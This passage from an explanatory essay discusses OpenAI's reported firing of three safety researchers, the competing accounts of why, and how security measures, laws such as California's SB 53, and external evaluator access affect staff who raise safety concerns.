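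OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns. It told NPR, whose story KJZZ carried, that the three researchers had broken its policies more than once and had mishandled information beyond their work with an outside evaluator. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a statement in which the company said it was extremely forgiving of good-faith mistakes. A spokeswoman said Signal was not an approved channel, but that its use was not the only reason for the dismissals. The researchers deny leaking anything and say they never received a written explanation.

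The public evidence does not settle who is right. OpenAI has not said what information the researchers mishandled, but a company that had found a real leak might keep quiet to avoid revealing more. Korbak points out that disappearing messages are common in Silicon Valley, but they also prevent an employer from checking what an employee has shared. When a company gives only a vague explanation, the remaining staff have no way to tell whether it caught a leaker or wanted to punish critics.

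That uncertainty is a cost of secrecy. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. His account is second-hand and he has an interest in the dispute, but the fear would be reasonable even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three dismissals. Twenty House Democrats later asked Altman to protect whistleblowers, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026).

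### Protecting staff who speak up

Good security also needs people who report problems. In 2024, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had warned its board about foreign espionage. By his account, quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI #8*, the company's personnel department told him that worrying about Chinese espionage was racist, and he later heard that his security memo was why he was fired instead of warned. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* instead reports that the company fired him for allegedly leaking confidential information. If his account is accurate, OpenAI dismissed a legitimate security concern in a clumsy attempt to avoid prejudice.

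RAND's list of measures for ISL2 includes whistleblower protection, so that staff can report "security concerns (including insider abuses)" without fear of reprisal. That protection would cover a memo like Aschenbrenner's, but the list does not mention concerns about a model's safety or reports to anyone outside the company. Some ISL4 measures would also make whistleblowers easier to catch. A hidden marker in a document identifies whoever leaked it, whether to a foreign spy or a journalist, and monitoring staff communications can reveal contact with either.

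American law protects some disclosures. The federal trade secrets statute of 2016 gives immunity to people who reveal a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected legal violation. California's SB 53 bars large developers from punishing certain safety staff who report a serious danger to the authorities or to responsible managers. Neither law clearly protects staff who talk to a nonprofit such as METR, although evaluators there may understand a technical warning better than most officials.

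Companies can also give outsiders access under agreed rules. When Anthropic let METR staff work inside the company, it told employees to share information with them except in a few categories, including model architectures, because of the high risk of leaks. The exception is understandable, since an architecture can be short enough to describe in conversation. But it could prevent METR from examining the kind of design change that worried the researchers OpenAI dismissed.

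The three safety researchers dismissed by OpenAI asked the company in an open letter to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are", according to Zvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. Such rules could name the approved channels, the people who may authorise a disclosure and the topics that need permission. They would take little effort and would also help security staff, because an employee who used an unapproved channel could no longer plausibly blame a misunderstanding.
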